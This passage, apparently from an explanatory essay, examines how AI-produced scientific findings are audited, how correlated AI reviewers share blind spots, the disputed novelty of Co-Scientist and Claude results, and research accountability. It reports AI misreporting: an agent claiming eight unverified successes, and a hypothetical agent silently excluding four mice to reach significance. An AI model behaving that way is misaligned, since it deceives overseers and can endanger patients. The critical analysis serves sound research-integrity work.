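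2. **Test:** it examined the idea with computer simulations.
3. **Evidence:** it attached the results of two tests to the hypothesis and certified each as trustworthy. The registry also stores results that the agent does not certify, but they cannot change the probability.
4. **Change of belief:** the agent raised the probability to 83%. The registry lets an agent mark a hypothesis as supported only at 80% or above, and as refuted only at 20% or below.

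The agent did not confirm all of its hypotheses. A textbook explanation based on the metals' electrons fell from 50% to 14%, and a revised version fell from 58% to 18%.

The registry shows what the agent recorded and in what order. It only ever adds entries, and each one is chained to the entry before it by a digital fingerprint, so a later edit to one entry would break the chain. (Someone who controlled the whole file could presumably rebuild the chain, so a cautious laboratory would keep a copy elsewhere.)

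The agent picks the probabilities itself, and the registry doesn't calculate them. By Bayes' rule, going from 45% to 83% means that the two results together should be about six times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. Readers can use the record to question whether the simulations were that decisive, but a materials scientist has to judge the answer.

The same agent also runs the tests and certifies the evidence. Across the three tasks, no hypothesis that started with a probability above 70% was overturned. Takahara and Mizoguchi note that the agent may have reserved high probabilities for ideas that deserved them, or may not have tested those ideas hard enough. They suggest adding automatic checks or an independent auditor.

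They also compared the agent with one that had the same language model and simulation tools but planned its work without the registry. The planning agent spent 83% of its classified steps on tests and none on updating beliefs. The difference between the agents is partly due to the study's design, because only one had a tool for recording beliefs. The comparison doesn't show that the registry led to more accurate conclusions.

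Even an accurate and complete record can describe a bad experiment. If the malaria laboratory forgot to test its drug on the human enzyme, the registry could correctly show the probability of a cure rising to 97% even though the drug was a general poison. In the perovskite task, the agent finished with a rule that it considered 96% likely. The rule describes how the simulation program behaves, and it is still unknown whether real crystals follow it.

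### Do experts catch the errors?

Queen and colleagues tested how well people find errors in an AI-written paper. They inserted 36 mistakes that misrepresented what the code or logs showed, leaving out the easiest ones. Eight machine-learning researchers then had an hour each to review the paper. Four had the paper and the code and could search by keyword but not use AI. Together, they found one error. The other four also had the full research record and an audit agent they could question about it, and they found an average of 3.5 errors each.

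The audit agent helped, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from its design and how much from the extra records. An ordinary coding assistant might have helped the first group nearly as much. The size of the gain is also very uncertain because each group had only four people. Even with the audit agent, the typical reviewer still missed about 90% of the errors. Reviewers also reported other problems, some of which may have been real flaws in the paper, since an AI system had written it.

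Scientists have an advantage when checking their own data because they know what it should look like. In *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses*, Hugie, Hatscher and colleagues (2026) watched ten researchers who study how cells are arranged in tissue. Each spent about an hour analysing their own images with Claude Science, Anthropic's research software. All ten checked results against images and said that an explanation and code would not be enough for them to trust a result they couldn't see.

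Participants checked the work unevenly. The observers counted 104 brief glances at results, 75 close inspections and 22 returns for another look. Claude Science also has a second AI model that looks for mistakes. It posted 400 messages during the sessions, but the observers recorded participants consulting it only 18 times, and 13 of those were glances.

Checking the work also meant dealing with software problems. One researcher wanted to see the cell boundaries that the agent had drawn on top of the original image, but the agent's script for opening an image viewer kept failing. A working view appeared 24 minutes after the first failed attempt, a delay that would tempt most people to give up in a one-hour session.

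The same researcher then noticed some unusually large cells. These were evidence that the agent had used an unsuitable method to draw the boundaries, but the researcher knew that cell size depends on the tissue and decided that they were "just big cells". Rosbach and colleagues found a related problem among 28 pathology experts who estimated the share of tumour cells in images. As Hugie and colleagues summarise it, the experts gave more weight to inaccurate AI estimates when those estimates agreed with their own initial errors.

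Fluent explanations can make this worse. Hugie and colleagues' participants said the agent's plain-language explanations increased their trust, with an average rating of 3.9 out of 5. In an earlier experiment, Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was correct. But Vasconcelos and colleagues later found that explanations can reduce over-reliance when checking is easy or valuable enough to be worth the effort. So an explanation that points to the exact cells in question is probably much more useful than a persuasive paragraph.

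Past success also affects how closely people watch. One of the biologists had trouble following what the agent was doing, but decided to wait because "it's done really well so fast". This is only one remark, and relying more on a tool that has worked is often reasonable, but the next task may be harder than the ones the tool has done well. Buçinca and colleagues found that interfaces that prompted people to think before accepting an answer reduced over-reliance, but participants gave the most effective designs the lowest ratings.

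### Seventeen hours to check twelve

A Kosmos run can last 12 hours and produces three or four reports with roughly 25 claims each, for a total of up to about 100. If a scientist needs ten minutes to check each claim, checking 100 takes nearly 17 hours, or more than two working days of the scientist's time. Because Kosmos can run overnight, a laboratory could start ten runs one evening and then have about a month of checking to do.

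A light check of a finding could plausibly take ten minutes. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), Kim, Yoon and colleagues asked 45 scientists to judge 2,960 criticisms of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The work took 469 hours, or 9.5 minutes per criticism. Judging a criticism is a different task from checking a finding, but both involve locating the evidence and deciding whether it supports the statement.

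Redoing the analysis takes much longer. Mitchener and colleagues assume that an expert needs two hours to complete a notebook of data analysis and 15 minutes to read a paper. They use these figures to estimate how much work Kosmos saves, but the figures also show roughly how long a full check would take. If 100 statements split as in the Kosmos accuracy test, 54 would rest on data analysis, 27 on the literature and 19 on interpretation. Reanalysing the data for the first group would take 108 hours, reading one paper for each statement in the second would take about 7, and checking the interpretations at ten minutes each would take about 3. The total of about 118 hours would be lower if several statements shared a notebook. Repeating everything in an average run, with its 166 analyses and 1,500 papers, would take about 700 hours, or four months of full-time work.

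A full check may still take less time than doing the research from scratch, since the scientist starts with a specific claim and doesn't have to explore the dead ends. It may also be unnecessary. If the main conclusion depends on five statements, a scientist can trace those in 50 minutes and then spend two hours on each notebook that matters to the conclusion. Checking a random sample of the other statements gives some idea of overall quality. If 10 of 100 statements are wrong, checking 20 at random takes 3 hours and 20 minutes and has about a 90% chance of finding at least one error.

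Laboratory work also requires materials, equipment and waiting time, so a team can usually replicate only a few findings. The base-rate calculation is still a good reason to replicate any important finding.

### Can another AI system do the checking?

If AI systems can do research in a fraction of the time, perhaps they can check it in a fraction of the time too, and this is already partly true. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) built a system in which one component looks for possible errors and another decides whether each is serious, minor or imaginary. It found errors in published papers, and the papers' own authors confirmed them. The design relies on the fact that confirming an error can be easier than finding it.

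AI reviewers can also compete with human ones. In the study by Kim and colleagues, 60% of the criticisms from a reviewer running on GPT-5.2 were correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48% for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. The comparison somewhat favors the AI, because it could choose its best criticisms, up to five per paper, while the human reviews averaged nearly nine. Still, about a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms raised issues that no human reviewer had mentioned, which is a good reason for laboratories to use them.

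A second AI review is less useful than independent confirmation if both reviewers tend to miss the same errors. Suppose each reviewer misses 30% of errors. If their misses were independent, both would miss only 9% (0.3 × 0.3). Now suppose that 20% of all errors lie in a blind spot they share, and that each independently misses one in eight of the others. Each still misses 30% alone, but together they miss 21%. Adding more reviewers with the same blind spot could not bring the figure below 20%.

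*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models' errors are correlated, especially when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reports that on one set of tests, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If they had picked wrong answers at random, they would have matched 33% of the time on a question with four options. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that errors become more similar as models improve, so using a better model as a reviewer may add less independence than its accuracy suggests.

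The evidence is mixed on whether it helps to have a model from another company check the work. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that when models judge answers, those from different providers share about as many errors as those from the same provider. Kim and colleagues found that pairs of AI reviewers overlapped in 21% of their criticisms, compared with 3% for pairs of human reviewers. A unanimous panel of AI reviewers can therefore add little to what one of them would contribute alone. The problem gets worse when a system keeps revising a paper until an AI reviewer rates it highly, because the paper may improve only in the ways that reviewer rewards. Ding and colleagues cite evidence that models favour text resembling their own.

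The material an AI reviewer can see may matter more than which model it is. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) points out that an AI reviewer with only the manuscript cannot tell whether the experiments took place. In an example from *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), an AI judge flagged a faulty answer only once it could see the three source passages. Instructions also matter. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) planted 145 errors in papers, and two older models caught only a small fraction of them. Adding a one-sentence instruction to verify the content roughly doubled the number they caught.

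Queen and colleagues directly measured how much the record helps with checking. They took 50 claims from a DiscoveryAgent report, falsified 25 and asked GPT-5.6-Sol to find the false ones. They scored it with F1, which combines the share of false claims it caught with the share of its flagged claims that were actually false. A perfect score is 1. With the full record, the model scored 0.965. With only the report, it scored 0.268 and evidently missed most of the false claims. Flagging all 50 claims as false would have scored 0.67.

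The way a system organises its record also affected whether audits caught errors. In a Kosmos report, the researchers changed the share of stars with data in one colour band from 44.3% to 58.7%, and only three of six audits noticed. The relevant summary didn't contain the true figure and only pointed to another file that did. Queen and colleagues designed DiscoveryAgent's records with such audits in mind, so the test favoured it. All the errors in the test were mismatches between a report and its record, so an auditor could score perfectly and still approve a badly designed study.

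Automated checking could still save a lot of time. Suppose 20 of 100 statements are wrong, about the rate in the Kosmos sample, and an AI auditor flags 16 of them along with four correct ones. A scientist can check the 20 flagged statements in 3 hours and 20 minutes, instead of all 100 in 17 hours, and only four errors remain. But those four may well be the plausible ones, which neither the system that wrote the report nor the auditor could recognise as mistakes, so it would make sense to spend some of the time saved checking statements that the auditor passed.

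Ordinary software can do some checks without an AI system's opinion. It can confirm that a cited paper exists, that the number in a report matches the one in the notebook, and that the code produces that number from the original data. Ding and colleagues describe an audit of an agent that claimed success on all eight of its tasks when none had been verified. The gap between claimed and verified success closed only when the agent had to pass checks built into the software. Such checks can run on every statement overnight.

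## How can anyone tell whether an AI system's finding is new?

A finding can pass all of these checks without being new. Published papers already supported six of the yeast conclusions that the robot Adam reached, and scientists objected that other researchers had proposed Robin's class of eye drugs before. Announcements tend to call such results "novel", a word that can stand for four different claims:

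- nobody has published the finding
- nobody knew it, even privately
- the AI system had no access to it, through its training data or its tools
- the system would find it again in a fresh run

Each claim can be true while the others are false. Suppose the malaria laboratory's system proposes that an antifungal drug blocks a parasite enzyme, and no paper mentions this. A team elsewhere may have shown it last year and still be writing it up. If someone on that team left the draft on an open web page, the system could have read it. And if the next twenty runs all propose something else, the laboratory has one good idea but no reliable way to get more.

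Whether a finding is new matters for deciding who deserves credit and for predicting how the system will do on the next problem. It makes no difference to a malaria patient who needs the drug to work.

### Borrowed tails

The best-known case of an AI proposal matching an unpublished result involves Google's Co-Scientist and a group at Imperial College London led by José Penadés and Tiago Dias da Costa. The group studies cf-PICIs, pieces of DNA that sit in bacterial chromosomes and can move to other bacteria.

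A cf-PICI needs a phage, a virus that infects bacteria, to move between bacteria. A typical phage has a head, which holds its DNA, and a tail, which attaches to a bacterium and injects the DNA. A cf-PICI has genes for making its own head but not a tail, so it uses a phage's tail. Most tails fit only a few kinds of bacteria, yet researchers had found nearly identical cf-PICIs in quite different species, which raised the question of how they got there.

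The Imperial group's experiments showed that the heads can leave the cell without tails and then join tails from phages that infect other species. The new tails let the heads enter different bacteria.

Before publishing this, the researchers gave Co-Scientist a short description of the puzzle and some background papers, but not their new experiments. Two days later it returned five ranked hypotheses. The top one was that the heads interact with tails from a wide range of phages. Penadés was so startled that he asked Google whether it had access to his computer, and Google said it did not. He also said the other four hypotheses made sense, including one that his group had never thought of and was now working on.

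However, New Scientist pointed out in 2025 that the background papers included one the group had published in 2023, whose title states that this family of elements "only steals bacteriophage tails to spread in nature". Co-Scientist therefore started with the idea of borrowed tails, and still had to propose that the tails could come from the phages of many species. Penadés replied that everything had been published, but in separate pieces, and that the system had put them together.

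Both points seem right. Much of ordinary science consists of combining published pieces, and the last step probably looks smaller now than it did to the people who had to find it. But the question also made the answer easier to find. Anyone who knows that the elements borrow tails, that tails determine which bacteria a particle can enter, and that the elements turn up in many species is most of the way to the answer. The researchers could write such a well-aimed question partly because they knew which puzzle was worth solving.

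This tested whether Co-Scientist could reach an unpublished answer without seeing it, and there is no sign that it had seen the manuscript. But a single match is hard to judge because it could be luck. If an expert could list ten plausible mechanisms, a system that ranked them at random would put the right one first 10% of the time and in its top five half the time. To tell skill from luck, Google would need to test Co-Scientist on many questions with unpublished answers and report the ones it got wrong.

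### An odd repeat in viral DNA

The second case has no agreed answer to check the result against. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* introduced the company's new biology laboratory and the laboratory's first result. Anthropic said Claude had reached this result "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

AI agents searched for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that read RNA and make matching DNA. Biologists have turned several into laboratory tools, and many more have no known function. The technical report by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, describes a survey of a database with 1.9 billion clusters of similar proteins. About 950 agents worked for 21 hours. According to Goel (2026), in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system*,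 they collected more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, picked out about 3,500 candidate systems and chose 20 for detailed analysis.

SMARTmania's *Claude prošel miliardy genetických záznamů a našel ve virech něco* describes the discovery. The instructions were to find enzymes with unfamiliar partner genes next to them, and did not mention repeats. A supervising agent sent another agent to examine the DNA beside an unusual group of reverse transcriptases. The second agent loaded the sequence as plain text, a string of the letters A, C, G and T, and noticed that a short motif kept repeating. It counted the repeats, measured the gaps, compared the pattern with known systems, searched the literature and wrote a report for the human scientists.

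Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. It consists of the enzyme, a partner gene and a row of 3 to 21 evenly spaced repeats. It occurs mainly in jumbo phages, which have unusually long DNA. The repeats resemble those in CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted to edit genes.

People did the laboratory work. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* describes two pieces of evidence that the repeats do something. The first comes from a 2022 experiment in which other researchers recorded the RNA that a phage called SA1 produced while infecting bacteria. In those data, the repeat region produced many small RNA molecules, which made up as much as 8% of all the phage's RNA fifteen minutes after infection. For the second, Anthropic's scientists put the repeat region into *E. coli*, which also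 produced small RNAs from it.

That is decent evidence that cells copy the repeats into RNA, but it doesn't show what the RNA does. Anthropic has not shown that the enzyme is active or that it uses these RNAs. The gaps between the repeats are several times longer than in CRISPR, and the genes for CRISPR's cutting proteins are missing. Anthropic still described the function as unknown when it edited its announcement on 28 October. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had gone further on the day of the announcement, writing on X that the company suspected a new gene-editing mechanism.

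Anthropic's claim of novelty covers only the row of repeats and the partner protein. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reports that the company acknowledged the enzyme was not new. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* points out that a 2021 paper in the *Journal of Virology* had already described a reverse transcriptase in a jumbo phage called MarsHill and a non-coding region beside it. Claude's contribution was apparently to notice that such a region contained regular repeats and to connect them with the enzyme and the partner protein as one system.

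### "Many of us know about these systems"

Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had been studying the same systems for four years. The fullest account is a New York Times story, which The Irish Times also published as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

Mestre came across the enzymes in 2022, and his colleagues nicknamed them "jumbotrons". In 2023, ReNegade Therapeutics, a company he had advised, filed a patent covering them and other reverse transcriptases. He says his team identified the RNA repeats and the associated protein more than a year before Anthropic's announcement, using the same 2022 infection data. None of this was in a published paper, but he had used Claude for years to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shown it drafts of his dissertation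 and of a paper on the jumbotrons.

Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work describing the system, that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts", and that its molecular biology team had no access to them.

These two accounts conflict less than the headlines suggested. Anthropic's reply concerns publication and access, while Mestre's strongest evidence concerns who knew about the systems. New York Times reporters reviewed his Slack messages, figures and conversations with Claude. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, said he and others had talked with Mestre about the systems for years. It therefore seems very likely that people knew about the systems before Claude's search, and quite possible that nobody had published a description of the repeats.

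No public evidence establishes that Anthropic used Mestre's work, and Mestre told CNN, in a story carried by Scripps News, that he could not demonstrate that the company took it. He suggested that either information about his work reached Claude through training, or people who know the field well steered the search more than the phrase "autonomous discovery" implies. He considers the steering more plausible.

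The scientists could have pointed the agents in a good direction even if they had never heard of jumbotrons. They gave the agents five examples of reverse transcriptases to start from, and they have not published the exact prompts. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, noted that four of the six people who wrote the report are senior molecular biologists, and that Peter Yoon came from the laboratory of Jennifer Doudna, who shared the Nobel Prize for CRISPR. Scientists with that background know where interesting systems tend to turn up.

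In mid-October, Mestre expanded on this argument in an interview published in Sabah as *Yapay zekadan 'çalıntı bilimsel keşif' iddiası* (2026). He said that the task had been narrow and that experts had prepared the data. He also said that Claude had access to his Google Drive and Slack, so it could have seen more than what he typed into a chat.

Yoon and colleagues, however, have evidence about how the agent noticed the pattern. The session transcripts show it reading the DNA and remarking on the repeats, which the team traced to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. If those signals respond to repeats in general, the agent didn't need to remember Mestre's work to notice these. But the transcripts begin after a supervising agent had already decided that this stretch of DNA was worth examining. Something learned in training could have influenced that decision without appearing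 in the transcripts.

The overlap in data is weak evidence for either side, though the resemblance is striking, as Mestre said. Public datasets covering all the RNA in a jumbo-phage infection are probably rare, so two teams asking whether the repeats produce RNA could easily use the same one.

### Would Claude find it again?

Ten further runs of the search reportedly missed the pattern. If so, the announced run was lucky, though the search's success rate is hard to pin down. A search that succeeds one time in ten would miss ten times in a row 35% of the time. That chance falls to about 6% if the search succeeds one time in four, and to 0.1% if it succeeds half the time. The original success shouldn't be counted as an eleventh run, because nobody would have asked about the success rate if that run had found nothing.

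A finding is no less real because the success rate is low. Human discoveries also depend on someone looking at the right thing at the right time, and a company that can afford one 21-hour search can afford fifty. But the success rate changes what a reader should expect from the next search. A laboratory that thinks Claude can find systems like this would set a quite different budget from one that knows only that Claude found one once.

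The misses slightly favour Anthropic's side of the dispute. A model that had learned from Mestre's drafts that these enzymes come with an interesting row of repeats should find them fairly consistently. Frequent failure is more likely if the agent just happened to read the right stretch of DNA. This isn't conclusive, because a faint memory of the drafts might influence only an occasional run.

### Testing for earlier work and for leaks

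An AI research system can check novelty by searching the literature, as Claude did before it reported the repeats. A search that finds no precedent makes it more likely that a finding is new, but doesn't prove it. Suppose that 30% of apparently new findings have a published precedent, and that a search catches 80% of precedents. If the search finds nothing, the chance that a precedent exists falls to about 8% (0.06/0.76). If the search catches only half of precedents, the chance is still about 18%.

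Agents can be worse at searching than their fluent summaries suggest. Luebbert, in a post on Anthropic's website, describes asking several research agents to fetch sequences from NCBI Virus, a public database. Even the strongest models were not accurate enough to build reliable datasets until her team gave them a conventional program for the job, which raised accuracy to nearly 100%. Fetching known records is a different task from looking for earlier discoveries, but an agent that misses records will also miss precedents. No search will find a manuscript that hasn't been made public, so the easiest additional check is to ask a few specialists, and Shipman could apparently have settled the matter this way with one phone call.

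Testing whether a model has absorbed a particular document is harder, but there are several ways to try:

1. Ask about details that appear only in the private material. If Claude connected the word "jumbotron" with these enzymes without searching the web, that would be suspicious, although the nickname could also have reached it through a talk or a public post. If it didn't, that would prove little, because a model can learn an idea and lose the name.
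2. Compare the model's predictions for the real text with its predictions for close paraphrases. A model that has trained on a passage often finds the original wording unusually easy to predict. This works best when the passage appeared many times in the training data, so a single draft might escape detection.
3. Change the evidence. Someone could scramble the repeats beside the ART enzyme and give the altered DNA to fresh agents. An agent that still reported a row of repeats would be drawing on memory. Planting similar repeats beside an unrelated gene would show whether agents notice them anywhere.
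4. Rerun the search with a model whose training data ended before the private work existed. A success would show that a model could do it without the leak. A failure would be ambiguous, since older models are also less capable.

The third test is the most attractive for the enzyme case because it needs neither private data nor Mestre's cooperation. It resembles Zhang and Li's experiment with swapped gene values, in which many agents kept the familiar answer. It tests how an agent recognises the repeats once it is looking at them, but not why it looked there.

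### Records that would settle the argument

Both disputes would be shorter if the right records were public.

| Record | What it could establish | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Training-data cut-off | Whether a document existed in time for the model to learn from it | Anything the agents looked up during the run |
| Search logs | Which papers, patents and files the agents opened | What the model already knew |
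| Full prompts | How far people steered the system | What the people who wrote the prompts had heard from colleagues |
| Repeated runs | How often the system finds the result | Whether the successful run depended on a leak |
| Dated notebooks | Who knew what, and when | Whether the knowledge travelled from one team to the other |

For Co-Scientist, the prompt was the most informative record because it showed that the system had the 2023 paper. For ART, the training cut-off date might be enough to rule out the more serious accusation. If the training data for Mythos 5, the model behind the search, ended before Mestre first told Claude about the repeats, training on his conversations can't explain the result. If it ended later, someone would have to check whether the data includes those conversations.

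Anthropic would have good reasons not to let Mestre search its training data himself, including its trade secrets and the privacy of other users. An independent auditor could search the data for his drafts under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the answer. The auditor could also read the full prompts to check the explanation that Mestre finds more likely. Publishing those prompts would be even simpler, and it is hard to see how that would harm the company.

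The patent might also have made the enzymes available to a model or a search tool, without anyone accessing Mestre's conversations. Patent offices normally publish applications 18 months after the first filing, so one from 2023 would have become public by the middle of 2025. The patent probably does not describe the repeats, if his team identified those later.

### Sharing unpublished work with an AI service

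Mestre has said he is winding down his projects with Claude and moving to other models. Finkelstein expects many scientists to hesitate to give unpublished results to AI tools. A mathematician raised a similar concern after OpenAI announced a solution to a problem he had been working on with the company's AI.

Moving to another company's model helps only if that company's terms are better. A scientist needs to know whether the provider stores the material, whether it trains models on it and which of its employees can read it. A provider can store a conversation for months to detect misuse without training on it. Terms can also vary by type of account. In 2025, for example, Anthropic began asking people on its consumer plans whether it could use their chats for training, but the change did not apply to business customers. Mestre used a private account. Anthropic said it did not train Claude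 on any user transcripts, which would include his regardless of his settings, but outsiders cannot verify this.

Organisations can pay for stricter arrangements. Anthropic offers enterprise customers a system that keeps their data in cloud storage they control, which the company describes as equivalent to retaining no data. A university could reasonably insist on something like this for unpublished work. It would also be wise to limit what an agent can open, because a scientist who connects a whole Google Drive to get help with one spreadsheet may be sharing colleagues' drafts too.

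If an AI provider protects privacy by keeping no copy of a conversation, it can't later help establish what the scientist disclosed, so the laboratory has to keep its own dated record. Posting a preprint is the surest way to establish priority, but it reveals the idea to competitors. A team that isn't ready to do that can publish only a digital fingerprint of its draft, a short code that would change if anyone altered a word. Nobody can read the draft from the code, but the team can later produce the file and show that it existed when the team published the code.

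## Who is responsible for research that an AI system has shaped?

A dated notebook can show who had an idea first. Responsibility for a false result is harder to assign, because several people may have relied on the same AI agent and on one another.

Suppose the malaria laboratory belongs to an American university and has funding from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). It gives an antifungal drug to 20 infected mice and leaves another 20 untreated. A week later, 11 treated mice and 6 untreated mice have cleared the parasite. If the drug did nothing, a difference at least this large would arise about 20% of the time (p = 0.20).

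The agent analysing the data notices that four treated mice still have very high parasite counts, so it labels them outliers and drops them. It also chooses to compare the share of mice that recovered rather than average parasite counts. Now 11 of 16 treated mice (69%) have recovered, against 6 of 20 untreated mice (30%), and p falls to 0.04. In its draft of the paper, the agent mentions excluding samples that failed quality control but doesn't say how many.

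The scientist in charge reads the draft, finds it convincing and submits it to a journal. Doctors already prescribe the drug for fungal infections, so a hospital soon starts a small trial in malaria patients and cites the paper as its justification. The drug doesn't work against malaria, and some patients get sicker before their doctors switch them to a standard treatment.

### What authors must disclose

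Many medical journals follow the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose *Use of AI by Authors* requires authors to state at submission whether they used AI and to describe how in both the cover letter and the paper. They can't list an AI system as an author because it can't be responsible for the work's accuracy, integrity and originality. Editors may treat failure to disclose AI use as misconduct in some circumstances. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE, 2023) takes the same position and explicitly includes AI that collects or analyses data. It holds authors fully responsible even for the parts that an AI tool produced.

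The publisher of *Nature* has a more detailed scheme in *Springer Nature journal policies* (2026), which sorts uses of AI into green (permitted), amber (permitted with human oversight, verification and disclosure) and red (forbidden). Dropping four odd mice wouldn't be green, even though data cleaning is one of the green examples, because green covers only uses that don't influence scientific judgement and dropping the mice decided the result. Recommending a statistical test is amber, and presenting the agent's analysis and conclusions as the scientist's own would be red. The agent's work on this paper could therefore fall into all three categories, and the scientist would have to find out what it did to know which apply.

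Disclosure alone might not have revealed the problem. The publisher's *AI guidance for researchers, editors and reviewers* asks authors to describe AI tools in the Methods section and to confirm in a separate declaration that they take full accountability. The scientist could truthfully write that an agent analysed the data and still not know about the four mice. In *Who is responsible when AI helps to write science?*, Braun (2026) proposes a more specific statement, in which authors would specify where AI shaped each human contribution. IHS's *Nature essay on AI, authorship, and responsibility* summarises his framework. An entry reading "the agent chose which mice to exclude" would at least have prompted a reviewer to ask how many were excluded.

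These rules assume that someone can check the whole paper. The ICMJE (2026) now recommends that all authors be able to review the data behind the results. This supports the assumption a little, but authors could follow the recommendation without actually reviewing the data. For collaborations between academics and companies, the ICMJE goes further and says at least one academic author should have accessed the primary data.

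A post on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog (2024) objects that many human co-authors can't answer for a whole paper either. A statistician may know nothing about how a colleague infected the mice. That weakens the argument for excluding AI systems from authorship, but it doesn't help the scientist here, because a paper by specialists usually has someone who can explain each part, and nobody in this laboratory can explain why the four mice are missing. Pennock (2024), in *AI and Responsible Authorship*, offers a better reason for the rule. He argues that authorising a paper as a fair account of the evidence matters more to responsible authorship than writing the text.

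Journals can't expect reviewers to notice when nobody has properly authorised a paper. Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* (2026) describes a conference where reviewers accepted three of four papers by Carl, an AI system, without knowing that an AI had written them with varying amounts of human input. The Scholarly Kitchen's *From Detection to Disclosure* (2025) found no uniform guidance for editors who suspect that authors have hidden their use of AI, and recommended asking neutrally before accusing anyone.

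Editors also have to decide how seriously to take the errors they find. *Computers can help us to do science, but they can't understand it* (Stevance, 2026) criticises NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, for its response to more than 100 invented citations in accepted submissions. The conference's board said that incorrect references did not necessarily invalidate the papers. This is true, but an author who didn't notice an invented reference may not have checked the data either, so a journal would have good reason to ask for the code.

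### When carelessness becomes misconduct

US health regulations define research misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. Falsification includes omitting data so that the record misrepresents the research, so dropping the four mice could qualify. The Office of Research Integrity's *Guidance on State of Mind* (2026) explains that a finding of misconduct also requires that the conduct departed significantly from accepted practice and that the person acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. The institution or the government must show that all of this is more likely than not.

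Recklessness is the most relevant of the three states of mind here. It means indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. It isn't enough to show that the scientist should have been more careful, unless the scientist knew that there was such a risk in the particular circumstances. The verdict therefore depends on details that the published paper would not reveal:

- **The scientist never looked at the exclusions and had no reason to suspect them.** This is probably honest error, which, as the Office of Research Integrity (2025) confirms, is not misconduct.
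- **The agent's summary warned that the result depended on excluding four mice, and the scientist submitted the paper without mentioning it.** This looks reckless, and perhaps knowing.
- **The scientist kept asking the agent to clean the data until p fell below 0.05.** This is plainly misconduct, and using an agent is no excuse.

The rule makes it easier for scientists to claim honest error if they never open the agent's log, because reading it may reveal a risk that they then have to act on. Developers' warnings could weaken that claim, though it's unclear whether a general warning that agents sometimes drop data would count as knowledge of a risk in a particular study. Universities can close much of this loophole, because the regulation, as published in the eCFR (the official online collection of federal rules), leaves them free to deal with conduct that falls outside the federal definition.

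The regulation applies to research funded by NIH and other parts of the Public Health Service, according to Bloomberg Law's *HHS Federal Rule Change Clarifies Research Misconduct Proceedings*. It doesn't cover research that a company pays for entirely with its own money. The National Science Foundation, another major US funder, also defines misconduct to include acts that a person commits through tools, including AI. NIH (2026) lists this definition among its resources on AI. Under that definition, a scientist can't blame the agent for deliberate falsification, but an unnoticed error doesn't become misconduct.

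### Whose idea was it?

NIH is stricter about AI in grant applications than in the research it pays for. It won't consider an application if AI substantially developed all or any section of it, because it wants the applicants' original ideas. It also limits each principal investigator to six a year, partly because AI tools have increased the number of applications it receives. UMass Lowell's *Supporting Fairness and Originality in NIH Research Applications* explains that if NIH detects AI in an application after making an award, it can refer the case for a misconduct review and take enforcement action.

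For the research itself, NIH mainly asks scientists to describe how they used AI and to confirm that the information is accurate. It warns that presenting AI-generated data as data from another source could be fabrication or falsification. The agent in the malaria laboratory may therefore analyse every measurement but may not write a substantial section of the grant application. This makes sense if the funder's main worry is receiving too many generic proposals, but the harm in this case came from the agent's analysis. The Office of Research Integrity is still developing fuller guidance on AI throughout the research process.

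Patent law also requires a human idea, and its test is more demanding. USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), the current US guidance, treats AI systems as instruments, like laboratory equipment. Only a natural person can be an inventor. The central test is conception, which requires the inventor to have formed a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention. A general goal or research plan is not enough. In February 2024 the office adapted a test for joint inventors to AI-assisted work, but it later withdrew that approach because an AI system isn't a person and so can't be a joint inventor.

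Suppose the scientist asked only for "a treatment for malaria" and the agent came up with the antifungal, the dose and the schedule. AIPPI's *USPTO issues new inventorship guidance for AI-assisted inventions* concludes that nobody is an inventor unless a human forms a definite idea of every claimed feature. But the guidance also lets inventors use ideas from others, so it is hard to say whether reading and understanding the agent's proposal counts as forming the idea. Examiners may not often raise that question, because the USPTO presumes that the people named on an application are the true inventors.

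A scientist can therefore be fully accountable for a paper without being the inventor of the treatment it describes. Journals require a person to stand behind the work, whoever had the idea. The patent office requires a person to have conceived the invention, but that person need not have checked the mouse data.

### The responsibility gap

If the scientist made an honest error and the agent can't be held responsible, it may seem that nobody is to blame for what happened to the patients. The philosopher Andreas Matthias named this problem the "responsibility gap" in 2004. Applied to the mouse study, the argument runs:

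1. A person is fully responsible for an outcome only if they controlled and understood the choices that led to it.
2. The agent's choices led to the false result, and the scientist neither controlled nor understood them.
3. The scientist is therefore not fully responsible.
4. The agent can't be responsible, because it can't answer for its choices or make amends.
5. The developer didn't choose to drop these mice and could not have predicted it.
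6. Therefore, no one is fully responsible.

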